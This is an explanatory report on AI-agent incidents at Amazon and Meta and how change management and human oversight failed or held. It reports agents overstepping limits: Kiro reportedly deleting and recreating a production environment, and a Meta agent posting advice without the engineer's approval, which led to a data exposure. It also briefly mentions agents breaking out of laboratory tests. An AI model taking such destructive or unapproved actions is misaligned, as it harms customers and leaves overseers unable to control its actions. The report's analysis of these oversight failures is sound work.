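# Production incidents caused by AI agents at large companies, and what they show about human oversight

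## How changes reach live systems and where agents come in

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or changing settings, to reach a goal set by a person. Since 2025, engineers at large companies have used agents to help build and run online services, and agents have played a part in outages, data exposures and deleted databases, most prominently at Amazon and Meta. Companies and journalists often disagree about how large that part was. To follow these disagreements, readers need to know something about how changes normally reach a system that customers are using, because companies had built checks into that process long before agents arrived.

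Engineers call the live system that customers use "production", to distinguish it from test copies. *Change Management*, a reader's notes on Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes to a live system. Companies therefore practise change management, a documented procedure for describing, checking, approving and releasing each change. Without it, engineers struggle to predict what a change will do and to deal with the problems it causes, according to *REL 8* (2020), a guide from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division.

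A change can be new code or a new configuration, which alters the settings the code reads but not the code itself. The risk of configuration changes is easy to underrate. Engineers at Google once changed a setting for YouTube's caching (the storage of frequently requested data for quick reuse). They were fairly sure the change was safe, but it crippled the service for 13 minutes, as Walcer, Guliani and colleagues recount in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*. More recently, *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) found that when engineers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, make repairs after incidents, they disproportionately change the parts of the software that hold configuration.

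### One setting, seven steps

A hypothetical online shop runs its checkout on ten servers. Each server receives about 150 requests a second and refuses anything above 200. Before a sale, an engineer wants to raise that limit to 300 but types 30. The change now has seven steps ahead of it: proposal, permission, review, execution, spread, detection and recovery. The names of these steps vary between companies. Clare Liguori, an AWS engineer, described one such process in detail in a public article in June 2020, which AWS (2021) later submitted to the US standards agency NIST. The article is the company's own account of how a typical team works, so it describes the intended process and cannot show how often teams deviate from it.

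The engineer first proposes a change by editing a file and writing a note that explains the edit's purpose. AWS keeps configuration in repositories that record every version, and releases it through a separate pipeline with the same safety mechanisms it uses for code. The written record helps people trace and explain changes later. Some teams also use a checklist, which includes whether existing monitoring covers the change and whether the team can easily undo it.

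Permissions determine who can make the change. Engineers distinguish the part of a system that serves customers (here, the ten checkout servers) from the control plane, which configures and directs that part. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* describes the control plane as the machinery that adds, deletes and modifies resources and carries those changes to where they take effect. Anyone with wide access to it can delete resources that thousands of customers depend on with one command. The usual defence is least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the permissions its task requires. In its submission to NIST, AWS applies this principle to software as well as people, and recommends comparing the permissions an account has with those it uses and continuously removing the unused ones. Least privilege would keep the shop's engineer out of the payments database, but it would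 not prevent the mistyped limit, because changing that limit is the engineer's job.

At the review step, a colleague reads the proposal to catch what the author has overlooked and to prevent one person from acting alone. Under two-person approval, a change needs the consent of someone other than the person making it. AWS's *Perform peer review for code changes* notes that most version-control systems can enforce this rule automatically. A stricter rule from a US government catalogue of security controls, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, requires two people qualified to judge whether a change is correct to approve and implement it. A colleague who reads "raise the limit" above an edit from 200 to 30 has a good chance of noticing the mismatch. The chance would be smaller if the engineer had written "adjust the limit", so the quality of a review depends partly on how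 clearly the proposal describes the change.

AWS calls this review the last manual approval before production, and software handles the deployment. The pipeline runs pre-deployment validation, the automated checks that a change must pass before it reaches production, first on isolated pieces of the software and then in test environments that resemble the live one. These checks stop faults that software can recognise, but they may miss a limit wrongly set to 30, because 30 is a valid number and a test environment with little traffic may never reach the limit. Catching that error requires checking that the value makes sense as well as that it is valid, for instance by rejecting any limit below current traffic. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends both kinds of check, and advises that a system given an implausible configuration should keep using the old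 one until a human approves the change.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tests how well dangerous changes can be identified at this stage at Meta, where changes already go through peer review, automated tests and small trial releases. It scores past changes for the risk of causing a severe incident, using facts such as the number of files touched and the change author's experience with them. Holding back the riskiest 5% of changes would have stopped 18.7% of the severe incidents, and stopping 84.6% would have required holding back half of all changes. A language model trained on earlier changes caught 1.4 times as many incidents at the 5% setting, but still missed roughly three quarters. Evidently, many harmful changes are hard to tell from harmless ones before they run.

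In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a small share of the system first and extends it only if nothing breaks. This limits the blast radius, which is how much of the system and how many customers a faulty change can affect. If the shop changes one of its ten servers, that server refuses 120 of its 150 requests a second, and 8% of all checkout requests fail. If it changes all ten at once, 80% fail. AWS's *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies* lists releasing to all of production at once as a common mistake. In the pipeline that Liguori describes, the first machine typically serves at most a tenth of requests in its area. The pipeline waits at least an hour before going further and at least 12 hours after the first region, and a change takes four or five business days to reach every region. However, Lorin Hochstein, who writes on software reliability, argued in an article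 summarised in SRE Weekly's *Issue #496* that a gradual release can hide a problem or make it harder to spot.

AWS relies mostly on alarms to detect problems, because nobody actively watches most of its releases. The alarms respond to symptoms such as failed requests and slow replies. If the shop's main alarm tripped only when 10% of requests failed, the fault on one server would not trigger it. AWS therefore attaches separate alarms to the first machine to receive a release. Such alarms are better at catching outages than data exposures, because a change that lets too many employees read customer records may not cause any requests to fail.

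The last step is recovery, usually by rollback, which returns a system to its state before the change. An alarm can trigger it automatically, often before the engineer on duty has begun to respond. Google advises engineers to roll back first and diagnose afterwards to shorten the outage. Recovery attempts can also cause damage. In the YouTube incident with the caching setting, engineers also tried a risky procedure for shedding load and set off a cascade of further failures. Walcer and colleagues concluded that teams should test recovery methods before an emergency. Rollback restores settings and code, but it can't recover a deleted record without a backup or undo the exposure of data that somebody has already read.

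Companies may also soon use agents more in recovery. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects some teams to make agents the first responders to alarms, which requires letting them act without waiting for a person. He thinks they will repair many faults, but he worries that in a complex incident an agent's repairs could make matters worse before anyone joins. People would then have to understand both the original failure and the effects of the agent's actions. He offers no case in which this has happened.

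### How companies rank incidents

Once a fault has done harm, the company gives the incident a severity level, which engineers abbreviate as "Sev" or "SEV" with a number. Each company defines its own levels, so the same number can mean different things. Sev 1 is the most severe level at Amazon, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, but the second most severe at Meta, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta's scale has also changed over time. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) describes an older version, from when the company was called Facebook, that ran from SEV3 up to SEV1, the most severe. A SEV1 then meant something like the loss of an entire product or data centre.

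Severity levels also reflect more than downtime. Abreu and colleagues list privacy, security and billing problems among Meta's grounds for declaring a SEV, so an incident can rank high even if the service stays up. Engineers also revise their judgement as they learn more. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *What does the term severity mean* reports that responders' sense of the severity sometimes swings wildly during an incident, and that some organisations use the levels to decide which repairs to do first. A reported "Sev 1" is therefore good evidence of how urgently a company treated an incident, but not a reliable way to compare incidents between companies.

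### Three ways an agent can contribute

Researchers define "agent" in slightly different ways. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, require that the system plan and act on its own by using tools, and exclude software that only completes a programmer's lines of code. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, treat autonomy as a matter of degree, defined by how much work the system does between points of human involvement. They stress that a company sets this level when it deploys the agent, so the same model on the same task can fail differently in different deployments.

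An agent can contribute to an incident by acting on the system, by advising a person who then acts, or by writing code that the company later releases. In the invented shop, the three might look like this:

- Told to fix a checkout fault, an agent uses the engineer's access to delete the checkout servers and build new ones.
- Asked why checkout is slow, an agent recommends the wrong setting, and the engineer changes it.
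- An agent writes a new discount calculation, a colleague approves it, and after its release the shop overcharges some customers.

The number of safeguards that apply differs among these cases. Code that an agent writes can go through every step from proposal to rollback, as a person's code does. An agent that acts directly may skip most of these steps. If its permissions let it issue commands to production, it can do so without changing a file or showing a colleague a proposal. Wang and colleagues put the AWS outage of December 2025 in this group, attributing it to an agent with an engineer's elevated access. Parts of their account are disputed, as discussed later. When an agent gives advice, the error enters before the first step. The person who accepts the advice then makes the change with their own permissions, so records of who did what may show only that person.

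The distinction also helps in reading company statements, which tend to deny that an agent contributed in one way without denying that it contributed in another. According to Futurism's *Panic Stations*, a Meta spokesperson emphasised that the agent in its incident had made no technical changes; an employee had acted on what it posted. Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused its store outages in early 2026 but accepted, as Roytburg reports, that in one of them an engineer had followed an agent's inaccurate advice. Both statements may well be accurate, but neither rules out that an agent contributed to the incident.

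The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face incident, which Hochstein discusses, had broken out of laboratory tests. Such breakouts are a different kind of event from incidents caused by agents given work on live systems.

### Where the person stands

A person can oversee an agent by approving an action before it happens, watching while it happens, or checking the result afterwards. "Human in the loop" strictly means the first, where the action can't take effect without approval, but people often use the phrase for all three, which obscures how they differ in practice. An approver can prevent an action by doing nothing, while someone watching has to notice the problem and intervene in time, and someone checking afterwards can only repair the damage.

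Actual practice is messier than this. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work, and found at least four kinds of oversight. Two match watching and checking afterwards. In the other two, which come earlier, developers configure an agent before giving it a task and work out a plan with it. Neither of these amounts to approving each action. For example, an engineer might agree to a plan to fix a checkout fault, and the agent might then issue forty commands that the engineer hasn't individually approved.

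The ordinary release route also mixes the positions. AWS describes a process in which a person approves the change at review, alarms monitor it, and an engineer usually returns only when an alarm goes off. This process stays the same when an agent writes the change, provided the agent's work still has to pass review. When an agent only gives advice, the strict definition is met without any special procedure because nothing happens until the engineer decides to make the change, though the engineer may not have checked the advice.

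## Agents acting with an engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer stopped working in one of Amazon's two cloud Regions (geographically separate groups of data centres) in mainland China. Customers could not use it to check their AWS spending, but they could keep running their own websites and applications. The outage drew little attention until February 2026, when the Financial Times reported that it followed changes made by Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon had launched in July 2025 and also sells to customers.

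### What happened to Cost Explorer

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed Kiro to make "certain changes", and that the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Nobody has published the engineers' instruction to Kiro, but a senior AWS employee said of this incident and an earlier one that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", which suggests that Kiro was repairing something.

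An environment is roughly the collection of servers, settings and sometimes stored data on which a service runs. Deleting and rebuilding one is an ordinary way to fix a fault in a test copy, which customers don't use. In production, doing so takes the service down until the replacement works. The public accounts don't explain which parts Kiro deleted or why recovery took most of a day. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) refers only to "part of the working environment" and gives 15 December as an approximate date. Amazon wrote an internal post-mortem but, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes, never shared it publicly. This is normal for AWS, which releases only about one full public post-mortem a year, according to The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards denies AI agent caused outage*.

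Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the report. The company attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", called it extremely limited and said no customer had contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected". In AWS, a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on.

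The two accounts overlap more than the tone of the rebuttal suggests:

| Question | The newspaper's sources | Amazon's position | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed? | A system for exploring AWS costs | Cost Explorer, in one Region | Agreed |
| Was an AI tool involved? | Yes, Kiro | Yes, by "coincidence" | Agreed |
| Did the engineer have unusual freedom to act? | Yes, no second person had to approve | Yes, the role was too broad | Largely agreed |
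| How long did it last? | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure | Disputed in tone only |
| What caused it? | An error involving the agent | User error | Disputed |
| Did Kiro delete the environment? | Yes | No answer | Unaddressed |
| Did the agent choose the deletion? | Yes | No direct answer | Unaddressed |
| What did Kiro ask, and what did the engineer approve? | Not reported | AWS declined to clarify | Unaddressed |

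Amazon's description of the scale is credible. Cost Explorer is a reporting tool, and a customer who finds it down can often look again the next day. The absence of inquiries therefore fits a minor outage, although it doesn't show how many customers tried to use the service. The outage sounds smaller in Amazon's own post, which places it in one of 39 Regions worldwide, than in the statement the company sent to The Decoder for *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which places it in one of two Regions in mainland China. Amazon's word "brief" is harder to accept, because the company has offered no duration to replace the reported 13 hours, which is a long time for any online service to be down.

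The most important gap is the deletion, which TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* observes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied. A column from the same week, *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026), opens by saying that AWS had confirmed the deletion for the first time. However, none of the AWS statements it quotes confirms it, and the columnist later complains that the company had left it out. The evidence for the deletion is still what four unnamed people told one newspaper.

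Amazon's silence on the claim that its own product had deleted a production environment is still fairly good evidence for the newspaper's account. Amazon wrote its post expressly to correct inaccuracies in the report, and disputed the cause, the scale and the existence of a second event. If the deletion claim were false, it would have been an obvious thing to correct. The silence could have other explanations, such as legal caution, so it doesn't confirm the account.

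Whether the agent chose the deletion depends on what led to it. An agent can delete an environment because an engineer told it to, because an engineer accepted its suggestion, or because it came to that step while carrying out a more general instruction. Only in the first case would the choice be entirely the engineer's. The four people described something closer to the third. Amazon replied that this was "not an AI autonomy issue," but that statement doesn't describe the sequence of events.

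### The alleged second incident

The Financial Times reported at least two outages. Three employees said the earlier one involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI chatbot that helps engineers write code. The report doesn't give the date, duration or affected system, or describe what Q Developer did. The senior employee's remark about engineers letting the agent resolve an issue covered both incidents, which would mean that Q Developer also acted directly, but that remark is the only evidence.

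Amazon's statements about this incident changed within about a day. The Financial Times quoted the company as saying, "In both instances, this was user error, not AI error." It also reported Amazon's statement that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both remarks imply that a second incident occurred. Amazon then wrote in its rebuttal, "The Financial Times' claim that a second event impacted AWS is entirely false."

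These statements contradict each other if the rebuttal means that there was no second event, but not if it means that the event did not affect AWS, or at least not the part that customers use. A fault in an internal tool would fit the latter reading. The AWS spokesperson's statement to The Decoder also supports it, since it describes a single "brief event" but then mentions safeguards introduced "Following these events". The statement to The Register, reproduced in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, uses the same plural. The plural could be a drafting slip, however, and the version in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* mentions the safeguards without the phrase.

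Some incident involving Q Developer probably took place, because Amazon first answered questions about it by assigning blame. Whether it counts as an AWS outage may depend on definitions. The senior employee called both incidents "production outages", but engineers sometimes use "production" for live systems that only colleagues rely on. "Entirely false" is stronger than Amazon's first statement supports, but the newspaper's claim that the cloud unit had suffered two outages may also be too strong if no customer could have noticed the earlier one.

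Later retellings made the incident look better established than it is. The original report dated only the Kiro outage to December and placed the other in recent months. A Reuters story reprinted as The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* dated both to December, and the later version by Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh kept that date. PC Gamer attributed both outages to Kiro. None of these articles adds its own source for the second incident, so they don't strengthen the evidence for it. TechTarget also describes a different problem with Amazon Q in 2025, in which a malicious prompt got into the product's extension for a code editor. That was a security breach, and nobody has connected it to the alleged outage.

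### How an agent inherits permissions

Amazon and its critics agree that permissions mattered. An engineer signs in, takes on a role and receives temporary credentials that prove it, then starts an agent on the same computer. According to AWS, an agent running on a user's laptop inherits that user's full permissions, including access to files, credentials and the network. Employees similarly told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator.

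When the agent issues a command, it attaches the engineer's credentials. The control plane checks whether the engineer's role allows the command, but not whether the engineer or the agent wrote it. It therefore treats a deletion that the agent generated in a few seconds the same as one that the engineer typed after an hour's thought. Unless the company labels the agent's commands separately, they also appear in the logs as the engineer's.

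This arrangement is avoidable. AWS contrasts the agent on a laptop with one that runs in a restricted environment under its own role. Inheriting the user's permissions is convenient because the agent can immediately do whatever the user can, and nobody has to work out in advance which permissions a task needs. But the agent also inherits every mistake in those permissions. Least privilege might have failed for months without consequences if the engineer didn't know about the extra permissions and never had a reason to use them.

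Two-person approval can stop applying in the same way. Employees told the Financial Times that the engineers in both incidents had not needed a second person's consent, which Amazon would normally require. The newspaper did not explain why. The rule may have covered only changes sent through the release pipeline, which a command given straight to the control plane would bypass. Or it may have exempted certain roles, such as those meant for urgent repairs, including this engineer's. Amazon's explanation that the role was unexpectedly broad fits the second possibility slightly better. In either case, an agent with the engineer's role also gets the engineer's exemption. The system counts the engineer and the agent as one person, so a rule that would have stopped a person from acting alone doesn't stop the two of them.

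As a further safeguard, Amazon says, Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action, and users configure which actions it can take. This prompt is part of Kiro, and the control plane neither requires nor detects it. Giving a role too many permissions does not switch the prompt off. Yet Amazon answered questions about the prompt by pointing to the role, so its explanation does not account for what happened at the prompt.

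In an interview quoted in *What really caused that AWS outage in December?*, an AWS spokesperson said the engineer had "thought that they had narrower privileges than they actually had". A person who believes this might reasonably approve a drastic proposal, or let the agent run without asking for approval, assuming the system would block anything dangerous.

An engineer at the online shop from the previous section might want to fix a checkout fault and believe that their role gives access only to the test copy. The agent proposes rebuilding the checkout environment, which sounds harmless, so the engineer agrees. But the role also gives access to production, so the control plane allows the deletion and the shop goes offline. A human was in the loop in the strict sense, but their approval provided little protection because they misunderstood what they were approving.

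Nobody outside Amazon knows whether the Cost Explorer outage followed this pattern. The senior employee's phrase "without intervention" suggests that Kiro may not have stopped for approval. Some readers infer from Amazon's emphasis on the default prompt that it did, but users can change the default, and Amazon has not said how this engineer had configured the tool.

### Could any tool have caused the outage?

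Amazon's case for "user error, not AI error" is scattered over several statements. Put together, it runs as follows:

- The outage happened because a role gave an engineer broader permissions than expected.
- The same problem could occur with any developer tool, with or without AI, or with a manual action.
- Kiro asks for authorisation by default and users decide what it may do, so people were in control.
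- Amazon has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools.
- Therefore the error was the user's, and the involvement of AI was a coincidence.

The claim about the role is the best supported. No source disputes it, and it is consistent with what employees said about inherited permissions. The access also surprised outside engineers. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, and that such access should require peer review "AI or not". This supports Amazon's view that access control failed.

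The word "user" is less well supported, because Amazon has applied it to two different mistakes. The first is a misconfigured role, which is the mistake of whoever set up the role or of a company that did not check it. The second is misunderstanding one's own permissions, which is the mistake of the engineer who used the role. The engineer may also have set up the role, but Amazon has not said so. If a colleague or an automated process created it, the engineer's main fault was to trust it. Amazon could then still be right that the agent was not to blame, but "organisational error" would describe the cause better.

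The outage required both an overly broad role and a command that used it. Amazon's explanation covers the role in some detail but leaves out the command. Restricting the role would have prevented the outage, and so would a decision to repair the environment without deleting it. Engineers have good practical reasons to concentrate on permissions, because they can correct a role reliably and can't guarantee what an agent will propose next time, but the command was still a cause of the outage.

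The claim that any tool could have done the same is true as a statement of possibility. Conventional software with the authority to delete things can do more damage than Kiro reportedly did, as AWS's far larger outage of October 2025 showed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* describes how automation managing DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, deleted records for DynamoDB, an AWS database service. The service was down for around three hours until engineers intervened by hand, and the wider disruption lasted about 15 hours.

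The October outage gives less support to the "user error" part of the argument. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software. So when conventional software deleted something it should have left alone, Amazon blamed the software. Amazon could answer that the October program departed from its design, whereas Kiro did what its user had allowed it to do. That difference is real, but it also shows how hard it is to apply the idea of a bug to an agent, since nobody specifies in advance which steps the agent should take to resolve an issue. If any permitted action counts as correct operation, no choice an agent makes within its permissions could be an AI error.

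The agent's involvement was a "coincidence" only if the outage would have been about as likely without it, not merely possible. Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding tasks at least once a week, according to the Financial Times. This supports Amazon's account, because with use that widespread, many outages will involve AI tools that did nothing to cause them. But the newspaper's sources said that Kiro carried out the deletion. If they are right, its involvement was not a coincidence, whoever deserves the blame.

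The likelihood of the outage without an agent depends on what the engineer would have used instead. The easier comparison is a script, a fixed list of commands. Even under the same over-broad role, a script runs only what its author wrote, so most of the role's surplus permissions stay unused. It might restart the wrong servers, or delete the right thing in the wrong place if it already contains a deletion command, but it won't add a deletion command when it hits an obstacle. A colleague can also read the whole script before anyone runs it.

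An agent composes its commands in response to what it finds. AWS tells customers that, unlike applications with fixed code paths, agents choose different tools or data depending on context, so customers "must assume an agent can do anything within its granted entitlements". The same article warns that agents work at machine speed, so the impact of misconfigured permissions grows quickly. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* calls agentic AI "a qualitative shift in how software operates".

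This advice is hard to reconcile with the argument that a misconfigured role is the same issue whatever tool is in use, because the same misconfiguration carries different risks depending on the tool. The warnings are general ones from a company that also sells security products, and none is about the December outage. But they show that AWS considers the difference between agents and scripts important enough to design controls around it.

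An agent resembles a human engineer in that both improvise, and an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But they may differ in which actions they would seriously consider. A cautious engineer who notices that customers are using a system will usually look for a smaller repair before deleting it, partly because they know how much harm an outage can do and who will have to explain it. According to AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, coding agents optimise for finishing the task "with no understanding of your organization's risk". If so, an agent may consider rebuilding from scratch a good option simply because it would resolve the issue.

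That is plausible, but none of the public material on the outage measures it. Researchers could test it by giving agents and engineers the same faults and permissions, then counting how often each chose a destructive repair. A difference would matter even if such repairs were rare. Suppose a role mistakenly gives access to production on 1,000 occasions, and engineers would delete something vital on one of them and agents on ten. The outage could then happen with any tool, as Amazon says, but switching to agents would still cause ten times as many. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more frequent with AI tools, but it has released no figures.

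An agent that displays every proposed command and waits for an answer may well be safer than a tired or careless engineer working alone, and safer than a script that runs to the end without stopping. This is the most persuasive part of Amazon's defence of Kiro, but it holds only if the prompt was switched on and made clear what Kiro was about to do. *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* contrasts an explicit request to delete and recreate the environment with a vaguer offer to clean it up and make it faster. An engineer who agreed to the explicit request would bear most of the responsibility, even if they had misjudged how much access their role gave. If Kiro had made the vaguer offer, or gone ahead without any prompt, much more of the decision would have been the agent's. AWS would not tell the columnist what Kiro had asked or how the engineer had replied.

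## People acting on an agent's wrong advice

In the December outage, Kiro reportedly carried out the deletion itself. In March 2026, Amazon and Meta each had an incident in which an AI tool only gave advice and an employee then acted on it. Both companies afterwards emphasized the employee's role. Amazon's online store failed several times within about a week, and many press accounts blame AI for the wrong failure.

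### Two store outages, three days apart

On Monday 2 March, Amazon customers adding items to their carts saw incorrect delivery times. The fault led to nearly 120,000 lost orders and about 1.6 million website errors, according to The Mainstream's *Amazon tightens coding controls after outages linked to AI tools*. In an internal review, Amazon named the coding assistant Amazon Q as a primary contributor. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) reports that Business Insider obtained an internal document linking a store outage to Q.

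On Thursday 5 March, a much larger outage cut Amazon's North American orders by 99%, a loss of 6.3 million orders. The internal documents attribute it to a change that a single operator released outside the formal process, with no automated validation, and don't link it to AI. The change therefore skipped at least two of the seven steps described earlier, review and pre-deployment validation. A staged rollout can't have contained it either, because a 99% fall means the change reached almost the whole store or something the whole store depends on.

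The six-hour checkout failure that dominated the coverage was the outage of 5 March. A Reuters report by Rooprai (2026) says that outage began at around 2 pm Eastern time. Complaints on Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of faults in online services, peaked at about 22,000 and had fallen below 650 by 8:16 pm. Shoppers described failed checkouts, fluctuating prices and order histories they couldn't open, and Amazon attributed the problem to "a software code deployment". The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a failure of nearly six hours with similar symptoms and the same explanation from the company, and Roytburg dates that failure to that Thursday.

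| | 2 March | 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| What customers noticed | Wrong delivery times | Failed checkouts, changing prices, missing account details |
| Orders lost | Nearly 120,000 | 6.3 million |
| What the internal documents cite | Amazon Q, as a primary contributor | One operator's change outside the formal process, with no automated validation |

Amazon lost about 6.4 million orders in the two outages, about 2% of them in the first, which was the AI-linked one. The figures for both outages are estimates, because a lost order is presumably one that Amazon expected and didn't receive, and some shoppers will have come back later. But Amazon lost more than fifty times as many orders in the second outage, so no plausible correction would make the first one larger.

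The damage from a faulty change depends on which systems it affects and how fast it spreads, so the ratio doesn't measure how dangerous wrong advice is. An engineer following bad advice could have broken the checkout instead of the delivery times. But anyone who cites six hours or 6.3 million orders as the damage from an AI mistake is using figures from a different event.

### How press accounts merged the outages

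The Mainstream's article shows the confusion most clearly. It lists the two dates separately, with the right number of lost orders for each, but it also describes the 2 March outage as lasting nearly six hours and causing the failed transactions of 5 March. A reader would conclude that Amazon Q had contributed to a six-hour checkout failure.

Other accounts mention only one big outage and attach the AI explanation to it. The headline of Roytburg's article attributes the website's crash to an agent's inaccurate advice, and the only crash the article describes is Thursday's. Harvey (2026), in *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website*, links the six-hour crash to AI-assisted changes, but Amazon specifically denies the headline's claim. heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* makes a similar connection. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, from its Accountable AI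 Lab, combines the six-hour failure with the bad advice into a single incident and draws lessons for executives from it. Some of those lessons may be sound even though the incident didn't happen as described.

The mistake is understandable, because the Financial Times published its report before the engineering meeting where Amazon planned to discuss the outages, and it mentioned a briefing note about AI alongside the one outage that readers were likely to remember. The newspaper added that the note hadn't specified which incidents the group would discuss, but many retellings left this out. Amazon also didn't date the incident that involved AI. Still, Tech Brew separated the outage linked to Q from the others, so journalists could have known the difference by 11 March.

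### What Amazon disputes

The meeting took place on Tuesday 10 March. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the store's technical infrastructure, had asked staff to attend a weekly session that is normally optional. Amazon accurately called it a regular operations meeting, but Treadwell had told staff that the store's availability "has not been good recently" and that this session would examine why.

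According to the Financial Times, the briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" over the previous few months, associated with several factors, including a large blast radius and changes engineers had made with the help of generative AI. Its list of contributing factors included new uses of generative AI for which the company had not yet fully established safeguards. Someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Tech Brew and *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) credit CNBC with reporting the deletion. Roytburg, writing for the same magazine as Nolan, says the Financial Times saw both versions. CNBC is more likely to be the original source, because the Financial Times article appeared before the meeting and doesn't mention a deletion.

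The deletion is hard to interpret, because whoever removed the passage may have thought it was wrong or that it would look bad if it leaked. Amazon doesn't mention the deletion in its public response. The original wording is still somewhat credible, because it was written for engineers who knew the systems and could have challenged it. But a manager seeking support for stricter rules might have overstated the problem.

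Amazon responded on 11 March with a post disputing the suggestion that AI-written code had caused several outages. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) gives the post's date and title. Amazon said that the meeting had covered a few unrelated outages within one week, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

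The post also says that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions, but not which ones. A copy of the article on an Italian university's mailing list refers to AI-assisted changes and AI coding tools, but not to AI-written code. That copy may already include the correction, so it doesn't establish whether the newspaper originally made the claim Amazon disputed.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in scope. An "AI-assisted change" can include one that an engineer makes by hand on an AI tool's advice, so Amazon can deny that AI wrote any of the code without contradicting the note. Roytburg also reports that the note's trend went back to the third quarter of 2025, whereas Amazon's answer covers a single week. AI could have been involved in one incident that week and also have contributed to a longer series.

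However, the note is weak evidence for that longer series. It named no incidents, so nobody outside Amazon can count how many involved AI or tell how much AI mattered in each. Job cuts may also explain a rise in incidents. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more "Sev2" incidents, which need a quick response to prevent an outage. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused an increase in outages. Since the company was reducing staff while promoting AI tools, either or both could have caused a rise in incidents.

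Differences in scope don't explain the disagreement about cause. In its post, Amazon says that in the one incident involving an AI tool, "the cause was unrelated to AI", and that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. But it also says the engineer was following inaccurate advice from an AI tool. Weak safeguards explain only why the error spread so far. If the engineer made the change because of the advice, the advice was part of the cause.

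Amazon neither dates this incident nor names the tool. It was very probably the 2 March outage, because the internal documents link that outage to Q and Amazon acknowledges only one incident with any AI involvement. If so, Amazon publicly described the cause as unrelated to AI after its own review had identified an AI tool as a primary contributor. If the two were separate events, Amazon's count of AI-related incidents is too low.

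Amazon also seems to have changed the wording of the post. Roytburg quoted it on 12 March as saying that "an agent" had inferred the advice, and Wharton's article has "an AI agent", but a later copy has "an AI tool". Amazon may have wanted a more accurate term or a less conspicuous one. Whichever term is used, the system gave advice and a person made the change.

### The data exposure at Meta

Meta's incident involved an agent more clearly. The Information first reported it, based on internal communications and an incident report, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed that it occurred. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer analysed it with an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on people's own computers. The in-house agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

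An employee at Meta followed an AI agent's wrong answer to a question, and for almost two hours engineers without authorisation could reach systems containing sensitive company and user data. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* identifies this employee as the person who had asked the question, while Futurism refers only to another employee. None of these accounts gives the question, the answer or the change that exposed the data.

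Meta's internal report cited other issues besides the agent's advice as causes of the breach, according to Engadget, but they are not publicly known. An access system that lets one employee's mistake expose sensitive data to many colleagues has a weakness of its own.

The harm from the exposure is also uncertain. Meta's spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled". Engadget and The Decoder both report that nobody appeared to have exploited the access, but Engadget attributes this claim to an unnamed source and The Decoder attributes it to the spokesperson. Either way, the claim is only as reliable as Meta's records of who opened what during those two hours.

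Meta defended the agent in a statement to The Verge, which Futurism quotes. The spokesperson said the employee had known they were dealing with a bot, citing a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply in the thread. According to the spokesperson, the agent had only answered a question, and the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing "other checks".

The disclaimer addresses the possible criticism that the agent had passed for a colleague. But labeling an answer as machine-written doesn't help the reader judge whether it is right. Someone who uses such tools every day will have seen the same label on many correct answers.

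Expecting the employee to have "known better" is also asking a lot. If Engadget is right about who acted, that person had gone to the forum because they didn't know the answer. The suggestion of other checks is fairer, since the employee might have consulted the team that owned the system or tested the change somewhere without real data. Meta hasn't released the details that would show whether either was practical.

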